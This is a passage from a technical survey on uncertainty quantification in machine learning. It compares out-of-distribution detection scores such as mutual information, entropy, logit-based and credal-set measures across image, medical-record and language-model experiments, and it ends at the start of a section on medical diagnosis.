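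Disagreement can still be a useful score. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025), mutual information detected OOD images better than two other measures of epistemic uncertainty for models trained on CIFAR-10. The paper notes Li and colleagues' objection and warns that the ranking may depend on the kind of OOD data.

### Modelling the inputs as well

Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando (2026), in *Position*, argue that predictions alone are not enough and that a model should represent the joint distribution of inputs and labels:

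p(x, y | D) = p(x | D) p(y | x, D)

The factor p(y | x, D) is the averaged prediction, and p(x | D) measures how plausible the input is given the training data. Aldomà and colleagues call uncertainty about this plausibility "domain uncertainty" and treat it as a third kind, alongside aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty.

Part of their argument is that mutual information, which measures disagreement, cannot exceed log₂ M bits in an ensemble of M equally weighted members, so five members can reach at most 2.3 bits, however strange the input is. This limit seems a minor problem for detection, since a detector only needs to rank inputs correctly. The confident agreement that Grefsrud and colleagues observed far from the data is more serious, and adding members that extend the same trend would not prevent it.

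Aldomà and colleagues tested five small networks, with about 68% accuracy on CIFAR-10, on a mixture of 80% CIFAR-10 images and 20% images of house numbers. Mutual information was not systematically higher on the house numbers. They then removed the most uncertain images and measured accuracy on the rest. Mutual information was the worst score for choosing which images to remove, while expected entropy and the highest class probability did better. The best results came from multiplying the predicted probability by the true density of the input. Nobody knows that density for photographs, so this result presumably relies on knowing which dataset each image came from. It shows how much a perfect model of the inputs could help, but a real model may help less.

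Aldomà and colleagues acknowledge that p(x | D) is hard to estimate for images and that generative models sometimes give OOD images a higher density than familiar ones. Li and colleagues add that, even when the exact density is known, the best score is the ratio of an input's density under the OOD source to its density under the training source, and the OOD source is usually unknown. In their example, in-distribution inputs follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and OOD inputs follow one with mean 2 and the same variance. Flagging inputs with low density under the correct in-distribution model gives an AUROC of 0.855, while flagging large values gives 0.921. The density score does worse because it also flags inputs far to the left, where in-distribution inputs are more common than OOD ones.

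A low joint probability of input and label can mean either that the input is unusual or that its label is uncertain. Assessing the two separately avoids this ambiguity. Mukhoti and colleagues' method, for example, checks feature density before entropy.

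## Two peaks that do not come from missing data

Plausible models can agree far from the training data, as in the example with two hypotheses, and they can also disagree on familiar inputs. Two peaks are not a reliable sign of a gap in the data. The tumour classifier produced them because no training scan had a density near 5, but they can also come from a network with far more weights than training examples, from the dropout method or, in regression, from an outcome that really does take two values.

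### Several peaks at ordinary inputs

Fisher and Marzouk (2025), in *Can Bayesian Neural Networks Make Confident Predictions?*, studied regression networks with d input features, one hidden layer of p ReLU units and n training examples. Nobody can compute the exact posterior over all the weights of such a network, so they simplified the prior. They drew 200,000 candidate settings of the inner weights at random from a Gaussian and allowed only these. Once the inner weights are fixed, the network is a Bayesian linear regression on the hidden units' outputs, and its prediction is exactly Gaussian. The full prediction is therefore a mixture of Gaussians:

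p(y | x, D) = Σ P(Θⱼ | D) N(y; mⱼ(x), vⱼ(x))

Here Θⱼ is the j-th candidate, and mⱼ and vⱼ are the mean and variance of its prediction. All candidates start with equal weight, so after training

P(Θⱼ | D) = Lⱼ / Σ Lₖ

where Lⱼ is the candidate's marginal likelihood, which measures how well it explains the training outcomes. Small advantages multiply across examples. If one candidate gives each outcome a 10% higher density than another does, its weight is about 14,000 times larger after 100 examples.

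Fisher and Marzouk varied n and p between half of d and twice d, for d = 10, 100 and 1,000 features. They counted the candidates whose final weight was above one in a million, a fifth of the starting weight. With 10 features, up to 98% of the candidates passed this threshold for several values of n and p, so the data had hardly narrowed the choice. With 100 or 1,000 features, often only one candidate passed when n was close to p, and the prediction had a single peak. When n was not close to p, many candidates passed, and the predictions plotted for d = 100 usually had several peaks.

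The change around n = p is related to the last layer, which has p weights to fit n outcomes. When p is much larger than n, the last layer can fit the training data whatever the inner weights are, so many candidates do well. When n is much larger than p, no candidate fits closely, and many do about equally badly. Near n = p, the candidates' scores differ most, and one tends to score clearly better than the others.

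Fisher and Marzouk drew their test inputs from the same Gaussian as the training inputs, so the peaks appeared on in-distribution inputs. Training data were still scarce near every test input, because with 100 features two random inputs are typically about 14 units apart, while each is only about 10 from the centre. Since this scarcity affects all inputs alike, several peaks at one input do not show that it is unusual.

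The experiment did not include OOD inputs. Its networks have no constant terms, so doubling an input doubles the output of every plausible function. The peaks then lie twice as far apart, but their number need not increase. Spread could therefore still rank distant inputs above familiar ones when the number of peaks could not.

### Would the gaps between the peaks fill in?

A real Gaussian prior is continuous and allows infinitely many settings of the inner weights. Fisher and Marzouk acknowledge that the settings they left out might change the result. One of them might explain the data so well that it dominates, or many might give predictions between the existing peaks and merge them. For example, two equal Gaussians three standard deviations apart have two peaks, but adding a third equal Gaussian midway between them leaves only one. They point out that even then, an approximation based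 on one good candidate would underestimate the uncertainty.

To test whether better candidates would remove the peaks, they constructed 1,000 settings that all explain the training data equally well and, according to their conjecture, about as well as any setting can. These settings make different predictions on new inputs, unlike trivial variants such as those made by swapping two hidden units, which changes the weights but not the function. With these candidates, several peaks appeared even at n = p, so the single peak found there earlier probably resulted from drawing candidates at random. The constructed weights were distributed much like draws from the Gaussian prior, though slightly more widely. However, that comparison ignored correlations between weights, and 1,000 candidates cannot show whether a continuous prior would fill the gaps between the peaks.

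With the constructed candidates, the variance of the predictions unexpectedly did not shrink when n, p and d grew in proportion, and in the sizes tested it rose. It had shrunk in the earlier experiment with random candidates, but Fisher and Marzouk suspect that was an artefact of the design. The lack of shrinkage is partly explained by the number of weights, which grows faster than the number of training examples. A network with 100 features and 170 hidden units has 17,170 weights, or 245 for each of 70 training examples. Doubling all three sizes gives about four times as many weights, 68,340, or 488 per example.

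Other ways of growing the model give different results. *Sieve-free ReLU Bayesian priors with near-minimax posterior contraction* (2026) studies networks with one hidden layer and a prior that does not change with the sample size. It proves that if the data are given less weight than in Bayes' rule, the posterior concentrates on the true function at close to the best possible rate. Theorems of this kind normally keep the number of input features fixed as data accumulate, whereas Fisher and Marzouk increased it. They also experimented only with regression and did not test the formulas they derived for classification.

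### Peaks that dropout creates

Dropout can produce multiple peaks whatever the data. *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?* (2021) points out that dropout's approximate posterior always has several peaks, even when the true posterior has one, because each unit is either on or off. With two units, the approximation has a spike at each of the four on/off combinations.

Suppose one unit adds 6 to the logit when it is on, another subtracts 6, and dropout turns each off half the time. The logit is then 0 in half of the passes, 6 in a quarter and −6 in a quarter, which gives class probabilities of 0.5, 0.998 and 0.002. The predictive distribution has peaks near 0, 0.5 and 1, even if thousands of training examples resemble the input. In a large network, the contributions of many units may blur these peaks together, but the spread still depends partly on the dropout rate, which the user chooses.

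### When the outcome itself has two values

In regression, a predictive distribution usually describes the outcome, not a probability, so its peaks can mean something different. Suppose every plausible model gives a coin a 0.5 probability of heads. With heads as 1 and tails as 0, the distribution of the outcome has two spikes, at 0 and 1, but the distribution of the probability of heads has a single narrow peak at 0.5. Two peaks in the outcome can therefore be the regression equivalent of class overlap, whereas two peaks in the class probability mean that plausible models give different probabilities.

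Fisher and Marzouk's peaks are in the predicted outcome, and they come from disagreement between the candidate models, because each candidate predicts a single Gaussian. If each model can predict several peaks by itself, we cannot tell from the averaged curve whether the peaks come from disagreement or from the individual models.

Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues separated the two causes in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (2017). Their networks have uncertain weights and receive a random number as an extra input for each example. With the weights fixed, varying this number produces a distribution of outcomes that can have two peaks. As in classification, average entropy measures noise and mutual information measures disagreement.

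In one test, each of 750 outcomes followed either a sine curve or a cosine curve, chosen at random, so at most inputs the outcome had two likely values, however much data there was. The measure of disagreement stayed low where training points were dense and rose only where they were sparse. A detector based on two peaks in the outcome's distribution would have flagged the dense region as well.

In active learning, the benefit of separating the two causes depends on the task. Choosing new examples by disagreement instead of total entropy helped little on this task but clearly helped on the "wet-chicken" problem, a simulation of a canoeist near a waterfall.

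Separating noise from disagreement also depends on how well researchers approximate the posterior. Many combinations of weights and random inputs can explain the same data equally well. *Mitigating the Effects of Non-Identifiability on Inference for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) compared approximations with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and found that a mean-field approximation fit the training data well but divided the uncertainty inaccurately between the two.

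### Why variance misreads such outcomes

Many regression methods assume that the outcome has a single Gaussian peak. If outcomes are 0 half the time and 1 half the time, the best-fitting Gaussian has a standard deviation of 0.5 and a mean of 0.5, a value that never occurs. *Efficient Analytic Uncertainty Quantification for Multi-Modal Regression* (2026), by researchers at Google and Google DeepMind, calls such a mean a "ghost value". It gives the example of video watch times, which can have several peaks because viewers engage with videos in different ways. Its solution uses a Bayesian last layer to predict a set of quantiles or the probability of each of many narrow ranges.

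This allows each model to predict several peaks, but the paper still measures epistemic uncertainty by how much the models' mean predictions vary. Guilhoto, Kaushal and Perdikaris (2026), in *A Mutual Information Lower Bound for Multimodal Regression Active Learning*, explain that this measure misses cases where models agree on the mean and variance of an outcome but disagree on the number and position of its peaks. The next table shows three pairs of equally plausible models.

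| First model's outcomes | Second model's outcomes | Variance of the means | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 or 1, equally likely | −1 or 1, equally likely | 0 | 0 bits |
| Always −1 | Always 1 | 1 | 1 bit |
| −1 or 1, equally likely | 0 (75%), −2 (12.5%) or 2 (12.5%) | 0 | 1 bit |

Averaging the models in each of the first two pairs gives the same two-peaked distribution, but only the models in the second pair disagree with each other. Both measures detect this. In the third pair, both models have mean 0 and variance 1, so the variance of the means is 0. Yet the models have no outcome in common, so a single observation would show which is right, and mutual information is at its maximum for two models.

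For continuous outcomes, mutual information has no simple formula. Guilhoto and colleagues use ensembles in which each network predicts a mixture of Gaussians, and they calculate a lower bound on the mutual information. They subtract an upper bound on the members' average entropy from a lower bound on the total entropy.

They tested this score in active learning on a simulation of five linked particles, each with two stable positions. Random noise can push a particle from one position to the other. Each method started with 100 labelled examples and chose 1,000 more. The average error, measured by the negative log-likelihood, was then 71 with the mutual information bound, 122 with the variance of the means and 518 with random choices.

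On the two other benchmarks, a method that spreads its choices evenly over the network's features did about as well as the bound. All three benchmarks are synthetic, and none measures OOD detection. The bound is also loose when there are many outputs. By its formula, an ensemble with eight members and 20 outputs, as in the particle test, can score at most about −1 nat, although mutual information is never negative. The bound can therefore rank inputs in that test but not measure how much the members disagree.

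Another drawback of variance is that it does not always rise when a distribution becomes flatter and more spread out (*On the QUEST for Uncertainty Quantification via Highest Density Regions*, 2026).

### Uncertainty that more data does not remove

Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, gives a simple counterexample to the idea that two peaks in the class probability should eventually merge as the training set grows. That idea follows from how researchers often define epistemic uncertainty, as the part of uncertainty that more data would remove.

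In one example, inputs are either 0 or 1, and all the training inputs are 0. Labels at input 0 are fair coin flips, while the label at input 1 always equals a hidden bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The training labels carry no information about the hidden bit, so the posterior distribution of the probability of class 1 at input 1 has two equal spikes, at 0 and 1, no matter how many training examples there are. The mutual information between the hidden bit and the label at input 1 therefore stays at 1 bit. Observing a single label at input 1 would reduce it to zero.

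Young concludes that the usual measure of epistemic uncertainty contradicts its usual definition. Mutual information counts all the uncertainty as epistemic, but no amount of additional training data reduces it. Young therefore divides uncertainty into three kinds: aleatoric uncertainty, epistemic uncertainty that more of the same data would reduce, and epistemic uncertainty that only data from elsewhere would reduce.

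The boundary between the last two is gradual in practice. If one training input in 1,000 is a 1, the expected mutual information after n examples is 0.999ⁿ bits, which is 0.37 bits after 1,000 examples and under 0.01 bits after 5,000.

The counterexample is encouraging for OOD detection. Like the Matérn kernels, it is an exception to Li and colleagues' argument about unlimited data, because the uncertainty remains at exactly the input that never occurs in training. However, the example relies on a prior that keeps both values of the hidden bit plausible.

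One objection is that few researchers take the definition literally. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026), for example, says only that epistemic uncertainty can be reduced in principle, whether by more data or by better models and theory. Young replies that practice often follows the literal definition. Active-learning systems respond to high epistemic uncertainty by collecting more of the same data, and researchers test their measures by checking that uncertainty falls as the training set grows. This reply is persuasive about those uses, but the counterexample does not refute the looser definition, because a label at input 1 counts as data. It also does not refute the definition of epistemic uncertainty as uncertainty about the true class probabilities, which does not mention data.

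Guilhoto and colleagues prove that mutual information vanishes as data accumulate, assuming that training eventually finds the correct parameters. That assumption fails in Young's example because the training inputs carry no information about the label at input 1, so the proof does not contradict Young. Guilhoto and colleagues also expect mutual information to remain large on OOD inputs.

Uncertainty about the weights can also remain when the data determine the predictions. Rügamer (2026), in *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks*, studies networks with more hidden units than they need. Two units can split one unit's contribution in infinitely many ways without changing the function, and no data can distinguish between these splits. Rügamer counts this as epistemic uncertainty, but it does not affect the predictive distribution because every split gives the same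 prediction. A posterior with many peaks over the weights can therefore give a single sharp peak in the class probability.

Young also argues that disagreement in an ensemble reflects how its members were trained. In one experiment, eight small networks learned to predict the label at input 1 across many versions of the problem, each with a different hidden bit and 10% label noise. The best single answer is 0.5, and all the networks learned it. Their mutual information fell from 0.231 nats early in training to 0.00035, while the true value stayed at 0.368. The two spikes had turned into a narrow peak at 0.5, the shape that normally indicates class overlap.

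Ordinary deep ensembles, which train on a single dataset, are closer to another case that Young analyses, in which linear models have more weights than training examples. Training never changes the weights in directions perpendicular to every training input, so the members keep their random starting values there. The variance of their predictions at an input x is α²‖x⊥‖², where α is the standard deviation of the starting weights and x⊥ is the part of x in those directions. With a Gaussian prior of standard deviation τ, the exact posterior variance is τ²‖x⊥‖².

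The ensemble's variance is therefore wrong by a factor of (α/τ)², but this factor is the same for every input, so a detector based on variance would rank the inputs correctly. A detector that counted peaks would be less reliable, because the number of peaks could depend on α. If the output were a logit with mean 0, the distribution of the class probability would have two peaks only when the logit's variance exceeded 2, and the choice of α could determine whether it did.

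## Detection scores compared on images, patient records and text

A detector has to reduce the draws for each input to one number. Several recent papers compared ways of calculating that number from the same draws. Mutual information, the usual score for disagreement, never came first in these comparisons, although it was sometimes close.

### Small sets of training images

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, Raina and Schmah (2025) trained networks on 500, 1,000 or 5,000 MNIST digits and on 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. With so few images, many parameter settings remain plausible, so a posterior should help more than with a large dataset. For each training set, they compared an ordinary network with a Bayesian one that used variational inference with independent weights and 500 draws. Both CIFAR-10 networks started from weights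 trained on ImageNet.

Besides entropy, the comparison included scores calculated from the logits. One is the largest logit, which is low when no class receives strong support. Another is a distance score, which measures how far an image's ten logits lie from those of its fifth-nearest training image (tenth-nearest for CIFAR-10). A class-adjusted version adds the distance to the nearest class and subtracts the average distance to the other classes, so an image about equally far from several classes scores higher. The Bayesian versions first average the logits over all draws. Mutual information has no single-network version.

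The table gives AUROCs averaged over four OOD datasets. For MNIST, these were clothing, Japanese characters, printed letters and characters from many alphabets. For CIFAR-10, they were house numbers, CIFAR-100, scenes and textures. The table leaves out the plain distance score, which usually did worse than the class-adjusted one.

| Score | MNIST, 500 | MNIST, 1,000 | MNIST, 5,000 | CIFAR-10, 5,000 |
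|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network: entropy | 0.468 | 0.733 | 0.794 | 0.905 |
| Single network: largest logit | 0.414 | 0.504 | 0.761 | 0.907 |
| Single network: class-adjusted distance | 0.849 | 0.870 | 0.940 | 0.903 |
| Bayesian: total entropy | 0.858 | 0.918 | 0.956 | 0.912 |
| Bayesian: mutual information | 0.867 | 0.904 | 0.953 | 0.687 |
| Bayesian: largest average logit | 0.892 | 0.935 | 0.964 | 0.926 |
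| Bayesian: class-adjusted distance | 0.904 | 0.938 | 0.964 | 0.909 |

When trained on 500 digits, the Bayesian networks classified 92.6% of test digits correctly, compared with 84.2% for the ordinary network, which may explain part of their advantage in detection. With 5,000 training digits, the accuracies were almost equal, at 97.9% and 97.0%, but the Bayesian networks' total entropy was still a much better detection score than the single network's entropy.

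The two best scores use the average of the logits and ignore their spread, but disagreement between draws can still affect that average. Suppose there are two classes, and one draw gives the logits (10, 0) while another gives (0, 10). The average is (5, 5), so the largest average logit is 5. If both draws had given (10, 0), it would have been 10. But it is also 5 if both draws give (5, 5), which is the pattern for class overlap, so the score cannot distinguish disagreement from overlap. This has little effect on MNIST and CIFAR-10, where few images are ambiguous, but it would matter on a dataset like Dirty-MNIST.

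Raina and Schmah suggest that scores based on logits do better because softmax discards information. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so the logits (12, 2) and (7, −3) give the same probabilities, and entropy and mutual information cannot distinguish them. The largest logit differs between the two, which helps if unfamiliar images produce low logits for every class. But in single networks trained on MNIST, the largest logit did worse than entropy, so averaging over draws must also matter.

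Raina and Schmah also examined the shape of the logits' distribution by applying Hartigan's dip test to the 500 draws of each logit for each image. Every logit was consistent with a single peak. The class probabilities could still have two peaks, since a Gaussian logit with mean 0 gives a two-peaked probability when its variance exceeds 2. When they compared whole logit distributions by Wasserstein distance, familiar and OOD images overlapped considerably. They conclude that the average captures most of the difference between the two kinds of image, and that variation among draws obscures that difference.

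Mutual information failed on CIFAR-10, with an AUROC of 0.564 for textures. Raina and Schmah blame the prior, which was a single Gaussian for each weight on CIFAR-10 but a mixture of two Gaussians on MNIST. Both Gaussians in the mixture are centred on zero, so it has only one peak, although they describe it as a flexible prior with several. The two experiments also used different networks, and only the CIFAR-10 networks were pretrained, so the cause remains unclear.

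### Dividing disagreement among the classes

Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, split mutual information into one part per class. Entropy is a sum over classes of h(p) = −p log p, so each class can be treated separately. Let μ be the average probability of a class and σ² its variance across draws. The second derivative of h is −1/p, so close to μ

h(p) ≈ h(μ) + h′(μ)(p − μ) − (p − μ)²/(2μ)

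Averaging over the draws removes the middle term and turns the last one into −σ²/(2μ). The members' average entropy is therefore lower than the entropy of their average by about the sum of these terms, and that difference is the mutual information:

mutual information ≈ Σ C_k, where C_k = σ_k²/(2μ_k)

in nats. With two classes, the sum is σ²/(2μ(1 − μ)), the approximation that Alamri and colleagues' account of losses also gives.

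Dividing by μ matters most for rare classes. The variance cannot exceed μ(1 − μ), so for a class with an average probability of 0.01 it stays below 0.01 however much the draws differ, but C_k can still approach 0.5.

A single total doesn't show which classes the draws differ on. For example, a classifier might sort patients into healthy, mild and severe. For one patient, half the draws give the probabilities (0.7, 0.3, 0) and half give (0.3, 0.7, 0). The first two classes each have a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.04, so the parts are (0.04, 0.04, 0). For a second patient, the draws differ in the same way on healthy and severe, so the parts are (0.04, 0, 0.04). Mutual information is 0.082 nats for both patients, but a doctor would want to see the second one sooner.

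Toure and Stephens found a similar difference in a network that grades diabetic eye disease from 0 to 3. Mutual information averaged 0.024 nats when the network mistook grade 3 for grade 0, and 0.027 nats when it mistook grade 3 for grade 2. The disagreement was concentrated on grade 2 in the first kind of error, while grade 0 contributed more in the second.

The parts also helped decide which images to refer to a doctor. When the 20% of images with the highest mutual information were referred, the network still graded 33.9% of the remaining serious cases (grades 2 and 3) as safe. Referring images by the larger of the two serious grades' parts reduced this to 30.2%, while using the larger of the two grades' raw variances raised it to 37.9%.

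The approximation becomes inaccurate when a few draws differ greatly from the rest. Suppose nine draws give a class a probability of 0.001 and the tenth gives it 0.5. C_k is then 0.22 nats, but the class's exact contribution to mutual information is 0.11. Toure and Stephens therefore check the skewness of each class's probabilities and treat C_k with caution where the skewness is large.

For OOD detection, the parts are added together again. One network was trained to classify clothing from Fashion-MNIST, then tested on Japanese characters from KMNIST. Another was trained to predict from 44 features whether adult intensive-care patients would die, then tested on newborns' records. The AUROCs are averages over five runs.

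| Score | Clothing against characters | Adults against newborns |
|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 0.665 | 0.688 |
| Sum of the variances | 0.710 | 0.778 |
| Mutual information | 0.724 | 0.802 |
| Sum of C_k | 0.735 | 0.815 |

The sum of C_k scored higher than mutual information on the images partly because it overestimates mutual information when the probabilities are skewed. They were more skewed for the Japanese characters than for clothing, so the error raised the OOD scores. The advantage is small. On the patient records it was 0.013, less than the standard deviation of the sum's results across runs (0.017), and with a deep ensemble the sum scored 0.753 and mutual information 0.752.

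No single class was enough for detection. On the patient records, the part for survival was 2.15 times as high for newborns as for adults, but the part for death was only 1.30 times as high and gave an AUROC of 0.740 when used alone. With two classes, both probabilities have the same variance, so the parts differ only in the average they divide it by. The network gave newborns an average probability of death close to zero. In the clothing network, single-class AUROCs ranged from 0.537 for ankle boots to 0.683 for bags.

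Toure and Stephens also tested whether label noise, which makes the classes overlap, raises mutual information. They replaced 10% to 50% of the training labels with random ones. In networks with a low-rank posterior over all layers, which restricts how freely the weights can vary, mutual information changed by at most 0.04% for each 1% rise in expected entropy. On Fashion-MNIST, the change averaged about 0.1% with a full-rank posterior or Monte Carlo dropout. When they froze a pretrained network and made only the last layer Bayesian, the change was between 0.7% and 1.8%. The gap is large, although the networks had different architectures. A detector with a Bayesian last layer may therefore flag familiar inputs whose labels are noisy.

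### Sets of predictions instead of distributions

Some researchers replace the distribution of class probabilities with a credal set, which contains every prediction they consider plausible, without weights. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built both from the same draws in *Set-based v.s. Distribution-based Representations of Epistemic Uncertainty*. Their distribution weights every draw equally. Their set contains every prediction in which each class's probability lies between the lowest and highest values that the draws give it.

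For example, five draws of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9 produce a range from 0.1 to 0.9, and so do draws of 0.1, 0.1, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9, but the variance is 0.10 in the first case and 0.15 in the second.

Wang and colleagues used six kinds of model, with four to ten draws each, and trained each model ten times. They scored the sets in three ways:

- The generalised Hartley measure expresses, in bits, how many classes the set leaves open. With two classes, it is simply the width of the range.
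- Maximum mean imprecision is the largest gap between the highest and lowest probability that the set allows for any group of classes.
- The entropy difference is the highest entropy of any prediction in the set minus the lowest.

The table gives average AUROCs. The ship classifiers received either ship images from other sources or corrupted versions of ordinary images.

| Score | Ships, other sources | Ships, corrupted | CIFAR-10, house numbers | CIFAR-10, clothing |
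|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution: mutual information | 0.869 | 0.825 | 0.766 | 0.864 |
| Distribution: variance | 0.866 | 0.830 | 0.769 | 0.847 |
| Distribution: Wasserstein score | 0.882 | 0.851 | 0.817 | 0.873 |
| Set: generalised Hartley | 0.886 | 0.856 | 0.830 | 0.880 |
| Set: maximum mean imprecision | 0.877 | 0.846 | 0.804 | 0.863 |
| Set: entropy difference | 0.852 | 0.793 | 0.780 | 0.874 |

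On all four tests, the best score used sets, but on both ship tests the worst score did too. Wang and colleagues conclude that whether sets or distributions work better depends on the score used. Among the scores for distributions, the Wasserstein score beat mutual information by 0.009 to 0.052. Wang and colleagues suggest that the Wasserstein score did better because it directly measures how far the draws lie from their centre.

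The entropy difference is flawed because it can give the same score to a narrow range of predictions and a wide one. With two classes, if the predicted probability of one class ranges from 0 to 0.5, the score is 1 bit. A range from 0 to 1 also scores 1 bit, because both ranges include 0, where entropy is lowest, and 0.5, where it is highest. The generalised Hartley measure gives the two ranges scores of 0.5 and 1.

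Sets may suit small ensembles because the range ignores whether five members split four to one or three to two, which is largely chance. But a single odd draw can determine the entire range, and adding draws can widen it but never narrow it. The generalised Hartley measure also requires a calculation for every subset of the classes. Ten classes have 1,024 subsets, but ImageNet's 1,000 classes have about 10³⁰¹, so Wang and colleagues consider the measure impractical for large problems.

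### A benchmark on ImageNet

The *probly* benchmark, by Hofman and colleagues, tests detection with ImageNet as the training data. Its near OOD images come from SSB-hard, whose classes closely resemble those in ImageNet, and NINCO, a set of photographs that people checked to make sure they contained no ImageNet class. The far OOD images are photographs of plant and animal species and of textures. The AUROCs are averages over three runs.

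| Method | Near OOD | Far OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.777 | 0.779 |
| Single network with temperature scaling | 0.788 | 0.803 |
| Variational inference, independent weights | 0.748 | 0.778 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.773 | 0.780 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.785 | 0.821 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.783 | 0.820 |
| Credal set from the same ensemble | 0.800 | 0.828 |

On near OOD images, the deep ensemble of ten networks improved the AUROC by only 0.006 over a single network. Temperature scaling, which divides all of one network's logits by a constant chosen on held-out data, improved it by 0.011. Variational inference with 100 draws did worse than a single network. Measures of disagreement were more useful on far OOD images, where both the ensemble and the Laplace approximation gained about 0.04.

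The ensemble's members started from the same pretrained weights and differed only through the randomness of training, which may have limited how much they disagreed. On CIFAR-10, where the members started from different random weights, the ensemble had a larger advantage on near images (0.901 against 0.872). Another ensemble, which needed less computation because its ten members shared every layer except the last, had AUROCs of 0.502 on near images and 0.498 on far images, no better than guessing. Its ten last layers were trained on identical features, so they probably learned nearly the same function.

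The score for the credal set was the entropy difference, which came last in Wang and colleagues' ship tests. Here it outperformed the mutual information of the same ten networks, so the ranking of scores depends on the data.

### Language models with Bayesian adapters

A posterior over all the weights of a large language model would take far too much memory, so Bayesian versions of low-rank adaptation (LoRA) place a posterior over only the weights that LoRA trains. LoRA fine-tunes a model by adding an adapter to each large weight matrix W. The adapter is the product AB of two much smaller matrices, and LoRA trains only A and B, leaving W unchanged. For a 1,024 × 1,024 matrix and a rank-8 adapter, this reduces the number of trained weights from about a million to 16,384.

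Dubovik, Marszałek and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning in Projected Subspaces*, shrink the adapter further. They calculate A and B from the pretrained weights, freeze them, and train only a small square matrix R between them, which has 64 weights at rank 8. They then use a method called SWAG, which fits a Gaussian posterior to the values R takes late in training. They fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa-large to judge whether English sentences are grammatical. The OOD inputs were sentence pairs from a paraphrase task and sentences from film reviews.

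| Adapter and score | Sentence pairs | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA: entropy | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Small adapter without a posterior: entropy | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| Small Bayesian adapter: total entropy | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Small Bayesian adapter: mutual information | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| Ordinary LoRA with SWAG: total entropy | 0.44 | 0.48 |
| Ordinary LoRA with SWAG: mutual information | 0.43 | 0.45 |

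With the small Bayesian adapter, total entropy detected unfamiliar text better than mutual information did. Dubovik and colleagues report that expected entropy, the aleatoric part of total entropy, separated familiar from unfamiliar text best. They show this only in histograms and give no AUROC for expected entropy alone, but the gap between total entropy and mutual information also supports it. These results conflict with the simplest interpretation of the shapes, in which disagreement, measured by mutual information, should reveal unfamiliar text and expected entropy should not.

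The high expected entropy on film reviews probably reflects low confidence shared by all the draws, since a film review is not obviously harder to judge for grammar than any other text. Wimmer and colleagues saw something similar in ensembles trained on very few images, where much of the apparent class overlap disappeared with more data. If every draw comes from a small region around one trained adapter, all the draws can give probabilities close to 0.5 on an unfamiliar input, producing a narrow peak there.

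The posterior did not clearly improve detection. Without it, the small adapter did slightly worse on sentence pairs but much better on film reviews. Ordinary LoRA was overconfident, with an average entropy of only 0.02 on sentence pairs and 0.05 on film reviews, but it still detected out-of-distribution inputs with AUROCs of 0.67 and 0.75.

Mutual information did better in *Prior Predictive Matching for Bayesian LoRA* (Kuśmierczyk, de Souza da Silva and Sendera, 2026), which also fine-tuned RoBERTa-large but used a Laplace approximation for the adapter. Three of the tasks were to classify reviews as positive or negative, with news articles as the OOD inputs. With between 64 and 4,096 training examples, mutual information reached average AUROCs of 0.79 to 0.81. It reached 0.83 to 0.90 for a model that sorts news articles by topic, with film reviews as the OOD inputs.

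These results are for one way of choosing the prior, the subject of the paper. If the entries of A and B have prior standard deviation σ, the entries of their product have variance rank × σ⁴. Kuśmierczyk and colleagues estimate this variance before fine-tuning. All the training labels depend on the same adapter, so the pretrained model's errors on two examples should be correlated if changing the weights would affect both in the same way. The strength of these correlations indicates how large the adapter's changes should be.

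On the review tasks, this prior gave a higher AUROC than the standard marginal-likelihood method in all 34 runs, and it beat choosing the prior on held-out data in 30 of them. On news topics, choosing the prior on held-out data gave an AUROC 0.01 to 0.02 higher than this prior did. The marginal-likelihood method was much worse on news topics with few examples but best with 4,096. As with the RBF kernel, a prior that gives the logits a larger variance can also turn one peak in the class probability into two.

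Dubovik and colleagues reported much lower results for mutual information, but the two papers differ in the posterior approximation, prior, task and OOD text. Distinguishing news from reviews may be easier than the tests Dubovik and colleagues used. Kuśmierczyk and colleagues report results only for mutual information, so their results do not show whether entropy would have done better.

### Between two good adapters

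An ensemble of adapters gives only a few points from the distribution of class probabilities. Dold, Sommer and colleagues (2026) examined the points in between in *On the Construction and Implications of Low-Loss Valleys in LoRA-based Bayesian Inference*. They fine-tuned several adapters for the language model Qwen 2.5 7B and joined them with a curved path through the space of adapter weights. They trained the path by repeatedly picking a random point on it and adjusting the path's bends to lower the training loss at that point.

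Along straight lines between adapters, the training loss rose to a distinct peak halfway. The curved paths lowered these peaks but did not remove them completely. When Dold and colleagues also let the path's fixed points move during training, the loss stayed low along the whole path, though this did not always improve predictions on test data.

They then followed the answer probabilities for multiple-choice science questions along the path. The probabilities shifted gradually from one answer to another, whereas the ensemble's members showed only jumps. This smoothness is guaranteed because the probabilities change continuously with the weights. If one adapter gives an answer a probability of 0.05 and another gives it 0.95, any path between them must pass through an adapter that gives it 0.5. Continuity doesn't guarantee that these undecided adapters also fit the training data, but when tested,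 many of those on the curved paths fit it fairly well.

Two clusters of ensemble predictions may therefore belong to one continuous spread. Fisher and Marzouk had a similar worry, that settings they left out might fill the gaps between their peaks. The path cannot show whether the exact posterior has two peaks, because that depends on how much weight the posterior gives the intermediate adapters. Dold and colleagues give every point on the path equal weight. When they weighted each point by how well it fit the training data, the predictions became overconfident and were little better than a single adapter's.

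Mutual information rose when the path connected more adapters, and rose further when Dold and colleagues added a penalty for similar predictions at distant points. They measured it on ordinary test questions and did not test OOD detection. As with Fellaji and colleagues' conflictual loss, more disagreement on familiar inputs does not necessarily improve detection.

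## Predictive distributions in medical diagnosis

A diagnostic program can refer uncertain cases to a specialist or withhold a prediction, much as an unsure doctor might order another test or consult a more experienced colleague. Several medical studies use the distribution of class probabilities to choose which patients to refer, then measure the program's accuracy on the rest.

The shape of the distribution could also help decide what to do next:

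| Shape | Usual interpretation | Response |
|---|---|---|
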